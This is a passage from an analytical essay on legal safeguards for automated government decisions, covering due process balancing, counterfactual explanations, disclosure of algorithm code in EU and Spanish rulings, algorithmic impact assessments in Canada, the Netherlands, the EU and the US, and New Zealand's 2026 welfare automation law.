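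A law can define these parts more or less precisely. Kaminski and Urban compare systems of challenge by whether they use precise rules or broad standards, and by whether the rights they give are procedural or substantive, treating each as a scale. "The agency must reply within 28 days" is a precise rule, while "the agency must give a fair opportunity to respond" is a broad standard. Both are procedural. A substantive right would affect the result, for instance by cancelling any debt for which the agency can't produce payslips. Precise rules are easier for a claimant without a lawyer to enforce, and Landau and colleagues stress that many people on low incomes have no lawyer and can't easily take time off work for a hearing.

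### How much procedure is worth its cost

American courts decide how much of this the Constitution requires with a balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). In that case, the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop a man's disability benefits without a hearing beforehand. Courts consider what the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk. They weigh these against the government's interests, including the money and staff time the safeguard would require.

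Suppose the agency stops payments as soon as its software flags someone. The private interest is strong, because the payment covers rent and food. The risk of error is very high, since 73 per cent of the flags are wrong. A claimant's lawyer asks for a modest safeguard, a letter that sets out the figures and allows two weeks for a reply before payments stop. If half of the 4,900 wrongly flagged people send in payslips that clear them, 2,450 keep their income. The government would have to read the replies and keep overpaying the other 1,800 people for two more weeks. A court would probably require the letter.

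The test is less favourable to a claimant who wants an expert to examine the code. Suppose the examination costs $60,000, the wrongful cut costs her $3,000, and the expert has a one-in-five chance of finding a fault that explains the cut. Her expected benefit is $600, so a court that considers only her case will refuse the examination.

Citron argues that this calculation is wrong for software because it counts the whole cost of the examination but only a tiny part of the benefit. Once a programmer fixes the fault, correcting every later case costs almost nothing. If the fault would cost 1,000 people $3,000 each, the expected benefit is $600,000, ten times the cost of the examination. On these figures, the examination pays for itself once the fault affects more than 100 people. She contrasts this with *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), in which the Supreme Court declined to give pupils facing short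 suspensions a full hearing. Schools would have had to pay for a hearing at every suspension, whereas an agency has to find a software fault only once.

Citron's argument depends on the agency repairing the software after it loses a challenge, and Robodebt showed that an agency may not do so. A judge also can't know at the outset how many people a suspected fault affects, although she could order the agency to disclose how many similar decisions the system has made.

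### Challenging a system without seeing inside it

A claimant can often win without knowing anything about the software. The student in the Robodebt example needed only her payslips and the statute, which showed that she had earned nothing in the fortnights at issue. A tribunal can also make the agency prove its case, so a debt fails if nobody can explain the figure. An advice centre that sees many refusals can compare them and notice, for example, that widows keep being refused. If the agency provides a test version of the system, advocates can enter invented cases and change one fact at a time to see how the result changes.

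Where this isn't enough, the claimant may want information about the system, which comes in several forms.

| Information | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | A programmed rule that departs from the statute | Errors in her file and, for a learned model, the weights that the software estimated from past cases |
| General account of the logic | Which factors count and roughly how, including any unlawful factor | Errors in her file, and code that doesn't match the account |
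| Her own data | Wrong, outdated or missing facts | Whether the system used correct facts lawfully |
| Counterfactual explanation | Which changes in her data would have changed the result | Whether the rule is lawful and how it affects other people |

A counterfactual explanation describes how a person's data would have had to differ for the outcome to change. Suppose a city awards hardship grants to households that score at least 50. Each household starts with 80 points, loses 2 for every €100 of monthly income and 2 for every €1,000 of savings, and gains 10 for each child. An applicant has an income of €1,900, savings of €4,000 and, according to the city's records, one child. Her score is 80 − 38 − 8 + 10 = 44, so the city refuses the grant.

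The city could truthfully tell her that she would have qualified with €300 less income, which would have brought her to exactly 50. It could equally tell her that she would have qualified with €3,000 less in savings, or with a second child, which would have given her 54. If she does have a second child, whom the city has wrongly registered at his father's address, only the last explanation leads her to the mistake. The explanation about income is just as accurate but gives her nothing to dispute. An agency that chooses which counterfactual explanation to send can therefore steer her away from a good challenge, even without meaning to. Sending her one for each factor would reduce the problem, though a learned model may have hundreds of factors.

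Now suppose the records are right and she has one child, but the statute requires the city to ignore savings below €5,000. The deduction of 8 points is unlawful, and without it she would have scored 52 and received the grant. All three counterfactuals are still true, because they correctly describe what the system would have done. The one about savings might alert a lawyer who knows the statute, but the applicant could easily take it to mean that she should have spent the money. To find an unlawful rule that the system applies correctly, someone has to compare the rule with the law, using the system's code or an accurate description of its logic.

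### What can stay secret

Agencies and their suppliers often refuse to release this information, saying that it is a trade secret or would help attackers. Landau and colleagues propose purchase contracts that bar contractors from using trade secrets to obstruct a challenge. Citron would require suppliers to publish their source code, with possible exceptions for systems such as the no-fly list.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered the question of trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. But the information the agency gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not given her an adequate explanation. The city of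 Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, although she had received no new information.

An expert appointed by another Austrian court thought CK should receive the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. He also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that this information was accurate.

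The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person subject to a solely automated decision has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on the case, CK must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how it used them. A complex formula doesn't satisfy this right, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because most people couldn't understand them. The system's complexity doesn't remove the duty to explain it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

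If a company believes that the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk, and the CJEU held that EU law rules out such a blanket exclusion. Letting a regulator or court decide seems a sensible compromise, but it leaves CK dependent on others to check the explanation. A clear and simple explanation can still be false, as the one she received apparently was. The judgment also does not guarantee her the comparison scores that the expert wanted.

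The right also applies only to solely automated decisions, so it would not help the café worker whose case an official had properly examined. Article 86 of the EU AI Act partly fills this gap. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI system, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if an official made it. But Article 86 does not give her a right to have the decision changed, and like the rest of the Act, it does not cover software that only follows rules written by people.

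Spain's leading case, the Supreme Court's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), concerned this kind of software. BOSCO is a government program that determines who gets the electricity discount meant for vulnerable households. The electricity company enters the applicant's details, BOSCO returns a green or red flag, and the company follows it. Neither the company nor the applicant learns the reason for a refusal unless the check fails to run.

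Civio, a Spanish foundation that monitors public institutions, said it had found errors in the BOSCO program without seeing its code. It argued that the program was wrongly rejecting widows and requiring a form of consent from large families that the rules didn't mention. In 2018 Civio asked for the technical specification, the test results and the source code. Spain's transparency council granted the first two requests but refused the code on the grounds that it was intellectual property. Two lower courts agreed, adding that disclosure would endanger security. In *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025), published while its final appeal was pending, Civio called intellectual property an excuse for hiding how such programs work.

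In September 2025, the Tribunal Supremo ordered the government to hand over the code. It accepted that the state owned the copyright, but noted that copyright exists mainly to reward creators and protect their investment, which matters much less when a public body writes software to carry out a public duty. The judges also accepted that disclosure makes a program's security weaknesses more serious, but this is true of all software, so treating it as decisive would mean that no agency ever had to disclose any code. They added that outside scrutiny can reveal weaknesses early, and that Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app. BOSCO's code contained no applicants' data.

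The judges also held that a description of how BOSCO works was not enough, because only the code would show whether its instructions match the legal conditions for the discount. The CJEU was considering a different need when it said that an algorithm is not an adequate explanation. CK wanted to understand one decision about herself, while Civio wanted to check a rule that affects every applicant. A widow refused the discount would probably get little from the code on her own, but an organisation that can read it could help her a great deal.

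Spanish courts must still weigh the interests in each case, so the ruling doesn't open all government software to the public. Here the judges gave weight to the discount's importance for poor households, the lack of reasons and the absence of an independent body to supervise such programs. They also suggested that the government could limit the use of the code or require confidentiality. Strict confidentiality could make it harder for Civio to tell refused applicants what it had found.

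## The view that an agency must justify a system before using it

Civio asked for BOSCO's code in 2018 and won its case in 2025, and electricity companies kept using the program in the meantime. Because of delays like this, some reformers want agencies to show that a system is lawful, accurate and worth having before it affects anyone's case. Officials would still supervise the system and claimants could still appeal, but there would be fewer mistakes to correct.

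The benefits agency in the earlier example could have tested its software before launch. Suppose it runs the software on 1,000 randomly chosen files and sends no letters. The software flags about 67 people, and an official investigates them all properly. At 12 cases a day, she finishes in six working days and finds that 49 of the 67 did nothing wrong. The agency can then raise the threshold, look for better data or drop the project. If it launches without the trial, about 6,700 people come under suspicion, 4,900 of them wrongly, and one official would need about 560 working days to investigate them all. The trial doesn't measure how many overpayments the software misses. To count those, the official would also have to investigate the other 933 files, which would take another 78 days.

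Some faults never produce a good individual complaint. If the software wrongly flags a woman, she can prove the error in her own case, but the tribunal that hears it will not normally decide whether three wrong flags in four is too many, or whether the agency could have avoided the problem by collecting fortnightly pay data from employers. These are questions about the whole system, and the agency has the data and staff to answer them. Under Robodebt, the department instead left individual recipients to disprove its figures.

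### Green's argument

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, goes further and argues that weak supervision does harm because it makes bad systems look acceptable. He collected 41 policy documents from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms. They include laws, bills, official guidance, and manuals and court cases about two controversial kinds of American tool, one that rates criminal defendants and one that screens families for child neglect.

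Twenty of the 41 documents, all of them laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by software, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others emphasise that officials must keep their discretion, and the strictest call for meaningful human involvement. Green compared these policies with research on how people work with algorithms and concluded that people can't reliably do any of the jobs the policies give them. The experiments behind that conclusion need a closer look, but his political argument is separate from them. A legislature worried about a crude risk score may allow it on condition that an official makes the final decision. If the official can't catch the errors, the legislature has permitted the score and gained nothing in return. When something goes wrong, the supplier and the agency's managers can blame the official.

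One of his examples is a Washington State law that lets agencies use facial recognition for certain purposes, provided that high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review". This law does make oversight a condition of using the technology, but a survey of policies can't show what legislators would have done if they couldn't require oversight. Some might have banned the tool, and others might have allowed it without conditions.

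Green proposes two stages for high-stakes government decisions. In the first, the agency justifies using the algorithm in writing. It may not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, is poorly suited to the decision or is untrustworthy, regardless of who supervises it. The agency must also produce evidence that the planned supervision works and that officials decide better with the algorithm than without it. In the second stage, the agency publishes the justification, and can't start using the algorithm until the public has had a chance to review the justification and a democratic process has approved it. Green doesn't want to ban government algorithms or let them decide without officials.

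This standard is hard to meet. An agency can test a model's accuracy on old files, but to learn whether officials decide better with its help, it has to have officials use it. It could do this with closed cases whose correct outcome it already knows, or in a trial where the scores have no effect on payments. Both cost money before anyone has agreed to the project. Democratic approval also takes time, which elected councils have little of. A council might debate one fraud model a year with some care, but it would probably approve fifty with little scrutiny.

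### A model from environmental law

The idea of making an agency study the consequences before it acts is much older than the software. Since 1970, the US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to publish a detailed statement of environmental effects, including alternatives, before they go ahead with major projects. The duty is procedural. An agency that honestly describes the damage a road will do may still build the road. But opponents can sue over a poor statement, and a court can hold up the project until the agency repairs it. (The Supreme Court told judges in 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, to give agencies much more latitude over what a statement covers.)

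The American law professor Andrew Selbst adapted this for policing in *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2017). He proposed that police departments publish "algorithmic impact statements" before adopting software that predicts crime. The statements would compare how well the available options work and how much each might discriminate. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues extended the approach to public agencies generally in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), a framework from the AI Now Institute in New York. An agency would define what it counts as an automated decision system, list the systems it has or plans to acquire, and assess their effects on different communities. It would also give outside researchers access to study the systems over time. The public could comment before the agency bought a system, and could challenge the agency if its assessment was inadequate.

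In a later article, *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), Selbst wrote that assessments have two purposes, to make developers think about harm while they can still change the design and to leave records from which lawmakers can learn what developers knew and tried. He expected the first purpose to suffer because assessments depend on cooperation from the organisations under scrutiny, and companies tend to use such duties to avoid liability. He thought the records might still justify the effort. He was mainly concerned with private firms. Agencies don't seek profit, but a department with a savings target also has reason to write a reassuring assessment.

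### Canada's questionnaire

Canada made this a compulsory procedure in 2019. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the senior official in charge of a programme must complete an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the results before a system goes into production. The directive covers software that follows fixed rules as well as machine learning, so a Canadian version of Robodebt's averaging would have needed an assessment. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive also covers software that only helps an officer make the final decision. An agency therefore can't avoid the duty by adding an official in name only, as it might try to do under Article 22.

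The assessment is a scored online questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026 version) divides the points as follows.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what the department reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, legal authority, effects on disadvantaged groups |
| System | 9 | 17 | What it can do, who built it, who answers for it |
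| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its results and whether it keeps learning |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | What kind of decision it makes or supports |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and income, and how reversible they are |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security, accuracy |
| **Total risk** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Whom the department consulted and what they objected to |
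| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 67 | Data quality, audit trails, appeals, privacy |
| **Total mitigation** | **41** | **77** | |

The risk points make up the raw score. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, it deducts 15 per cent from the raw score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level: Level I up to 25 per cent, Level II up to 50, Level III up to 75 and Level IV above that.

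Suppose the benefits agency's fraud software gets 90 of 169 risk points, or 53 per cent, which puts it at Level III, "high impact". The agency also has 62 of 77 mitigation points, or 80.5 per cent, just enough to qualify for the deduction. The software's score falls to 76.5, or 45 per cent, which moves it down to Level II, "moderate impact". With 61 mitigation points, the agency would have had 79.2 per cent and the software would have stayed at Level III. Any system with a raw score from 86 to 99, about a third of the Level III range, could drop a level in the same way.

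That drop from Level III to Level II removes several requirements. Under the directive's April 2023 text, a Level III system must have specific points at which a person can intervene, and a person must make the final decision. The department's deputy head, its most senior civil servant, must approve the system before it operates. The department must also train its staff through courses and publish plain-language documentation about the system. A Level II system may make decisions without direct human involvement and doesn't need the deputy head's approval. In place of the courses and published documentation, the department need only give staff written documentation and clients a plain-language notice. At either level, the department must have at least one outside expert review the system.

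The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025. According to its *Progress on AI in government*, the changes were meant to increase transparency, make senior officials more accountable and improve testing. Under the May 2026 instructions, human involvement still increases with the impact level.

A reasonable argument for the deduction is that departments need some reward for good safeguards, and that a system with reliable data and a working appeals process is less dangerous than one without. But the deduction is crude because it has no connection with the particular risk that made the score high. A department could earn it with excellent privacy measures when its real problem was a model that flags too many foreign-born claimants. It could even earn it without consulting anyone, since consultations are worth only 10 of the 77 points and the other 67 make up 87 per cent.

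Departments also earn some mitigation points for things they must do anyway. Every system, whatever its level, must offer people any means of appeal the law gives them, yet a department's answers about appeals count towards the deduction. The Secretariat partly addresses this problem by not lowering a system's level further when the department carries out the measures required at that level. Only a new assessment can change the level.

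The total can also hide a severe effect in a single area. Even if a system got all 52 points for its impact on people, those points alone would give it a score of 31 per cent, which is Level II. In practice, such a system would also get points for its data and algorithm. Still, it seems odd that data can add more to the "impact level" than the effects on people can.

### When nobody knows the answer

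The Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department that can't say whether it has an audit trail gets no credit for one. But for risk questions, the same rule makes a system appear safer the less the department knows about how the system could hurt people.

The same software, this time with no deduction, scores 90 points. If the project team doesn't know the answers to questions worth 6 of those points, the score falls to 84, or 49.7 per cent. The system moves to Level II without anyone having lied or made it safer, and the directive no longer requires a person to make the final decision.

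The instruction on unknown answers is easier to defend at the start of a project, when much is undecided and a team that had to assume the worst might give almost every proposal a high level. Departments must complete the assessment at the beginning of the design phase and again just before production. The early assessment relies on guesses but can still influence the design. The later one should have better facts, but by then the department has spent its money and announced a launch date. Requiring both is sensible. However, the instruction applies to both, and a department that still can't answer a risk question just before launch has learned something important about its project. The Secretariat could ask it to select the highest score at that stage, or to leave the question open and explain why.

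Departments must also review their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people or are at Level III or IV.

### Three other designs

The Dutch, European and American designs rely less on points. *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), usually called the IAMA, sets out a structured discussion about human rights. Utrecht University first developed it for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021 and revised it in February 2026. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget, which sets management rules for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025.

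| Design | Trigger | Main questions | Publication | Power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Any system that makes or supports a federal administrative decision about a client | Scored questions on risk and mitigation | Final results, before production | Deputy head must approve at Level III and the Treasury Board at Level IV |
| IAMA | High-risk AI, and other algorithms with direct legal effects or that affect how government categorises people | Purpose, data, use, alternatives, and whether the effect on rights is justified | Encouraged | Team goes back to the drawing board if a test fails; a responsible official or politician decides |
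| AI Act Article 27 | First use of most listed kinds of high-risk AI by a public body or provider of public services | Who may suffer harm, how, and what the organisation will do about it | Summary in an EU database | Regulator receives the results but need not approve them |
| M-25-21 | AI that is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety | Purpose, benefit, data, effects and cost | Yearly list of AI uses and summaries of waivers | Agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless it grants itself a waiver |

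The IAMA has five parts: why the agency wants the algorithm, what data and methods it uses, how officials will use the results, how it affects people's rights, and a final weighing-up. The team discusses the goal before anything technical. The team also has to say whether officials can depart from the output, whether they may lose skills by relying on it, and how the agency would get rid of the algorithm if it stopped being useful.

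In the part on rights, the team rates the interference as light, medium or serious, based on how important the affected aspect of the right is and how badly the algorithm would restrict it. This rating sets the standard for the next two tests. For a serious interference, the algorithm must be very likely to achieve its goal, and there must be no other way to achieve it. For a light one, a small improvement and a less thorough search for alternatives may be enough. If the team can't justify the algorithm on either test, it has to stop and rethink. The team can skip these tests if a specific law or court ruling already settles whether the interference is justified.

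The assessment therefore depends heavily on what the agency does with a result. If a flag only leads an official to phone the café worker, the interference is probably light. If it suspends her payments at once, the interference is serious, and the agency would have to explain why a phone call wouldn't do. Gerards and colleagues even write that undesirable effects always come from an algorithm's use and context, not from the algorithm itself. Robodebt gives this claim some support, since the disaster began only when the department used an existing data match to raise debts.

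At the end, the team writes advice on whether to use the algorithm and on what conditions. The responsible official or politician then decides, and must consciously accept or reject each remaining risk. Gerards and colleagues admit that nobody can weigh cost savings against privacy in a completely rational way. They want a named person to weigh them openly, which also gives a later inquiry someone to question. But that person may well be the one who requested the system.

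The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* requires less justification. An organisation must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, who is likely to be affected, and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also describe its human oversight and what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. The list doesn't require it to compare alternatives or explain why the benefits outweigh the harm, so an agency could report a serious risk, describe a complaints process and launch the system. It must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products, but doesn't need that authority's permission. Other laws may still prevent the launch. Under the GDPR, for example, an organisation must consult the data protection regulator if its planned use of personal data would remain highly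 risky despite its safeguards.

Public authorities must also register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database and submit a summary of the assessment's findings, according to the AI Act Service Desk's text of Annex VIII. Systems for policing, migration and asylum go into a non-public section, so an advocate may be able to read about a benefits model but not about one that sorts asylum claims.

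The European obligation was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027. The regulation also lets agencies reuse parts of their GDPR data protection assessments and requires the European Commission's AI Office to produce a questionnaire template. Systems already in use before the new date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although providers and public authorities must bring high-risk systems meant for use by public authorities into compliance by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that launches a fraud model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore run it for well over two years before these duties apply. It's unclear what Article 27 would require at that point, since it calls for an assessment before first use.

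The American memorandum has an advantage over Article 22 of the GDPR because a system can count as "high-impact" whether or not an official oversees the decision. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in realistic conditions and complete an assessment. Someone in the agency who didn't work on the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to apply these practices to high-impact systems.

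An agency must stop using a system that fails to meet these requirements. This sounds stronger than anything in Article 27, but the agency itself decides whether the system complies. Its chief AI officer can also waive a requirement by finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency has to publish a summary of its waivers, but not the assessments. Like the AI Act, the memorandum leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, whereas the Canadian and Dutch designs cover it.

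### Who does the assessing

In most of these designs, the project team carries out the first assessment, because it knows the data, can still change the system and costs the least. The IAMA suggests a group of four to seven people, including at least a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer, meeting for about five hours in total. That takes 20 to 35 hours of staff time, plus preparation and the lawyer's research. Privacy-Web's *IAMA nuttig hulpmiddel voor gesprek over mensenrechten* reports that in pilots of the earlier version at 15 Dutch government organisations, participants valued the discussion between legal, ethical and technical staff, though some found the process slow.

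A project team also wants its project to go ahead, and its members may have promised savings to the managers who will read the assessment. Some teams lack the skill to do an assessment. FRA (2025), the EU's fundamental rights agency, interviewed developers, users and experts in high-risk AI and found that many who build, sell or use such systems don't know how to systematically assess the risks to people's rights.

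Canada adds a review by outside experts for systems at Level II and above. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), reviewers should normally have at least five years' relevant experience, and the department should allow enough time for the review, for example one to three months. The reviewers start by checking the department's answers against other evidence, because a wrong answer may have produced the wrong impact level. If they find discrepancies, they should stop until the department has dealt with them. This is probably the best protection against convenient gaps in the questionnaire, but a system gets no peer review if missing answers have pushed it down to Level I.

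The department also chooses the reviewers and may pay them. The guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest and recommends that any fee be documented and go to the reviewer's institution where possible. It also warns departments against agreeing to review each other's work. Reviewers should see the model where possible, but they don't have to reproduce its results, so they may miss an error that the documents don't mention. The department must publish either the full review or a plain-language summary, which it writes in consultation with the reviewer.

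An independent auditor could go further by rerunning the system on real files and comparing error rates between groups. This costs more and requires access to personal data and sometimes to a supplier's code. The auditor may also know little about benefits law, and so confirm that the software works as designed without noticing that the design is unlawful. If the agency hires the auditor, it can replace a critical one with someone more lenient for the next audit. To avoid this, a court, a parliament or a regulator could choose the auditor and require the agency to pay.

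Regulators are more independent of the project and see many agencies, so they may recognise a mistake they have seen elsewhere. But they have few staff and depend on what an agency tells them. In the Robodebt case, an official misled the Ombudsman. Requiring a regulator's approval would give it more power than only notifying it, but would also give it an incentive to delay. People will blame the regulator for approving a system that goes wrong, but few will notice the overpayments or slow decisions that continue while it holds up a good one.

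The people a system will affect know things that none of these assessors do. A casual worker can explain that her café pays late at Christmas, and a welfare-rights adviser knows which letters clients leave unopened. Affected people have little to gain from hiding a system's faults, although a group may care more about its own members than about other claimants or taxpayers. Taking part requires time, which people with the least secure jobs are least able to spare. Agencies could pay people for that time and approach advice centres as well as individuals. The Canadian guide recommends including affected groups in the peer review where possible, and the IAMA team has to record whether affected people have a say, but neither gives them a veto.

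The stage at which these people join matters a great deal. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that whoever designs an assessment determines what counts as an impact, by choosing which effects to measure and treating those measurements as stand-ins for harm. The choice may depend on what is easy to count or what the organisation is prepared to answer for, and it can leave out much of the harm people suffer.

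In the benefits example, the project team will probably count false flags, since it has the figures, but it may treat a flag that an official clears within a week as harmless. The café worker might have borrowed money to pay her rent that week, and her sister might have seen the letter and decided never to claim. Neither effect appears in the agency's error rate, and the second even looks like a saving. If claimants help choose the measures, they can ask the agency to track missed rent and abandoned claims from the start, rather than object to the omission once the assessment is finished and nobody has collected the data.

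## Two views that doubt the safeguards: automate more freely, or do not automate

People wait for officials to decide their cases by hand while an agency consults claimants, hires reviewers and tests its software. Some critics conclude that the burdens of these safeguards outweigh their benefits and that governments should automate more freely. Others think the safeguards make it too easy to automate decisions that governments should leave to people, or shouldn't be making at all.

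### The case for automating more

Delay harms people who need a payment. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2020 that about 110,000 people died between 2008 and 2019 while waiting for a final decision on a disability benefits appeal. A faster decision wouldn't have cured them, but it would have given those who were entitled an income in their last months.

Officials also disagree with one another. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, found that Colombian asylum seekers in Miami's immigration court had a 5 per cent chance of success before one judge and an 88 per cent chance before another. Few people would start by automating asylum decisions. But the gap shows how much an outcome can depend on which official decides the case, whereas software at least gives identical files the same answer.

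*Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) concludes that American law generally lets federal agencies hand decisions to machine learning. Coglianese and Lehr answer the objection that officials can't give away powers Congress gave them by arguing that a learned model has no aims of its own, and that someone at the agency has to specify mathematically what it should predict or maximise. On due process, they apply the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*. They argue that an agency can measure a model's error rate on past cases, and that further procedure adds less if the model is very accurate.

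They acknowledge that a lawful system may still be a bad idea, and that some uses may need extra safeguards. Their due process argument also works better for claimants as a group than for any one of them, because the café worker can't learn from a low error rate whether her own case is one of the errors.

The best-known estimate of how much software might improve on human judgement comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which studied bail decisions for more than 750,000 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges had to release each person or jail them until trial, and state law required judges to consider only the risk that the person would miss a court date. The researchers trained a model to predict that risk and simulated using it in place of the judges' decisions. They estimated that the city could have jailed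 the same number of people and had up to 24.7 per cent fewer missed court dates, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in missed dates.

Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so the estimates assume that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. But a judge may have jailed a defendant with a mild record because the defendant said in court that he was leaving the country, and the model had no data on such statements.

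The researchers partly solved this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges, who received similar cases. They took the people whom lenient judges had released and had the model choose which of them to jail, until it had jailed as many as a stricter judge would. Everyone it chose had been released, so the outcomes were known. The model chose better than the stricter judges. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges, also did better than the judges, which suggests that some of their departures from their usual practice were noise.

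This is good evidence that judges were misjudging risk, but weaker evidence for the exact percentages, which still depend on the assumption about jailed defendants. The results also come from a simulation, and real judges often override such tools. Benefits agencies that investigate only the people they suspect have a similar gap in their data.

If software outperforms officials, a compulsory human check could make the results worse. Suppose software decides 1,000 claims and gets 950 right. An official who checks them all corrects 20 of the 50 mistakes but wrongly changes 30 correct decisions. Only 940 are then right, and every claimant has waited longer.

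*Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) proposed that the AI Act, then a draft, require a test of human oversight for every high-risk use. In its simplest form, the test would compare outcomes when an official is involved with what would have happened without the official. If oversight didn't prevent harm, the law would limit or prohibit that use. Walter thinks oversight can work, and that officials may get better at it if they learn how their past decisions turned out. The final Act mentions automation bias but doesn't require his test.

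The test would need to count some mistakes more heavily than others. If the official's 20 corrections restored payments to people who had been wrongly refused, and her 30 mistakes were small overpayments, the check might well be worth keeping. If she failed the test, Walter would stop relying on her, but the system could still make harmful mistakes. Green would ask whether the agency should use the system at all.

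Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues more broadly that American government has accumulated too much procedure. Revising one air-quality standard took three years, drew 700,000 comments and changed a single number. He thinks AI is best suited to high-volume decisions with little discretion, such as many benefit claims. When one of several thousand officials is biased, a successful appeal corrects one decision and probably doesn't change how that official decides the next, whereas a court-ordered correction to an algorithm changes every later case. Citron used much the same reasoning to argue for more procedure. Robodebt showed that a software mistake spreads as easily as a correction.

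Caputo would leave choices between competing values to people. He would also have agencies keep a dossier on each system's purpose, testing and versions, and go through a new procedure when an update effectively changes the rule the system applies. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards. His proposal would therefore give up some case-by-case procedure and rely heavily on assessment, so its success would depend on the quality of the auditors.

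### New Zealand's 2026 law

New Zealand has put a version of this view into law. The *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* lets the Ministry of Social Development approve automated systems to make any decision under the legislation it administers, whereas the previous law allowed this only for a short list of matters. According to the New Zealand Parliament, the bill received royal assent on 4 June 2026. Its main provisions took effect on 1 July, with others following on 4 September and 30 November.

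The Ministry of Social Development's *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* describes a winter heating payment that software grants to more than 900,000 people. The decision rarely needs any thought, but making it by hand would take about 600 staff working full time for eight weeks, or roughly 12 minutes per person.

The law still requires the ministry to have a standard for automated decisions, and the bill lists seven topics the standard must cover, including accuracy, bias, transparency and human oversight. The ministry must consult the Human Rights Commission and the Privacy Commissioner before approving or changing it. The current version, in the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), requires the ministry to assess accuracy and bias before it automates a decision. The ministry must also tell people the outcome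 and how to challenge it, and a person must handle any challenge. If the ministry can't sufficiently reduce bias, it must put an official back into the process. The law therefore moves the official's involvement to after the decision, much as Britain's does, and keeps the assessment beforehand.

In the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), the responsible minister, Louise Upston, promised to automate only straightforward decisions that need no discretion. The standard is looser, allowing the ministry to automate discretionary decisions once the legal risks have been "mitigated, removed, or accepted by the Business Owner", meaning the person accountable for the process. It also covers machine learning, although the ministry describes its current systems as rules-based. A future minister could therefore automate much more than Upston promised without asking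 Parliament.

The bill also changes what happens when people don't reply. According to the Ministry of Social Development's *Departmental Disclosure Statement* (2026), software will continue a benefit if the recipient confirms at a regular review that her details are correct, and suspend it if she doesn't respond in time. A New Zealand Gazette notice confirms that this began on 1 July for two benefits paid to people caring for other people's children. When a dependent child turned 18, the ministry used to keep the child on the caregiver's benefit until the end of the year if it heard nothing. Now software removes the child unless the caregiver shows that the child is still in education and financially dependent. The ministry expects this change to save NZ$20.5 million over five years.

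Upston says the changes will reduce errors and unnecessary debts, and free staff to help people find work. But the ministry concluded in its own analysis that automating the regular reviews wouldn't make correct payments more likely, because it already reviewed these benefits every year. For children turning 18, it thought staff might improve accuracy by examining each case, but that this would take them away from other work.

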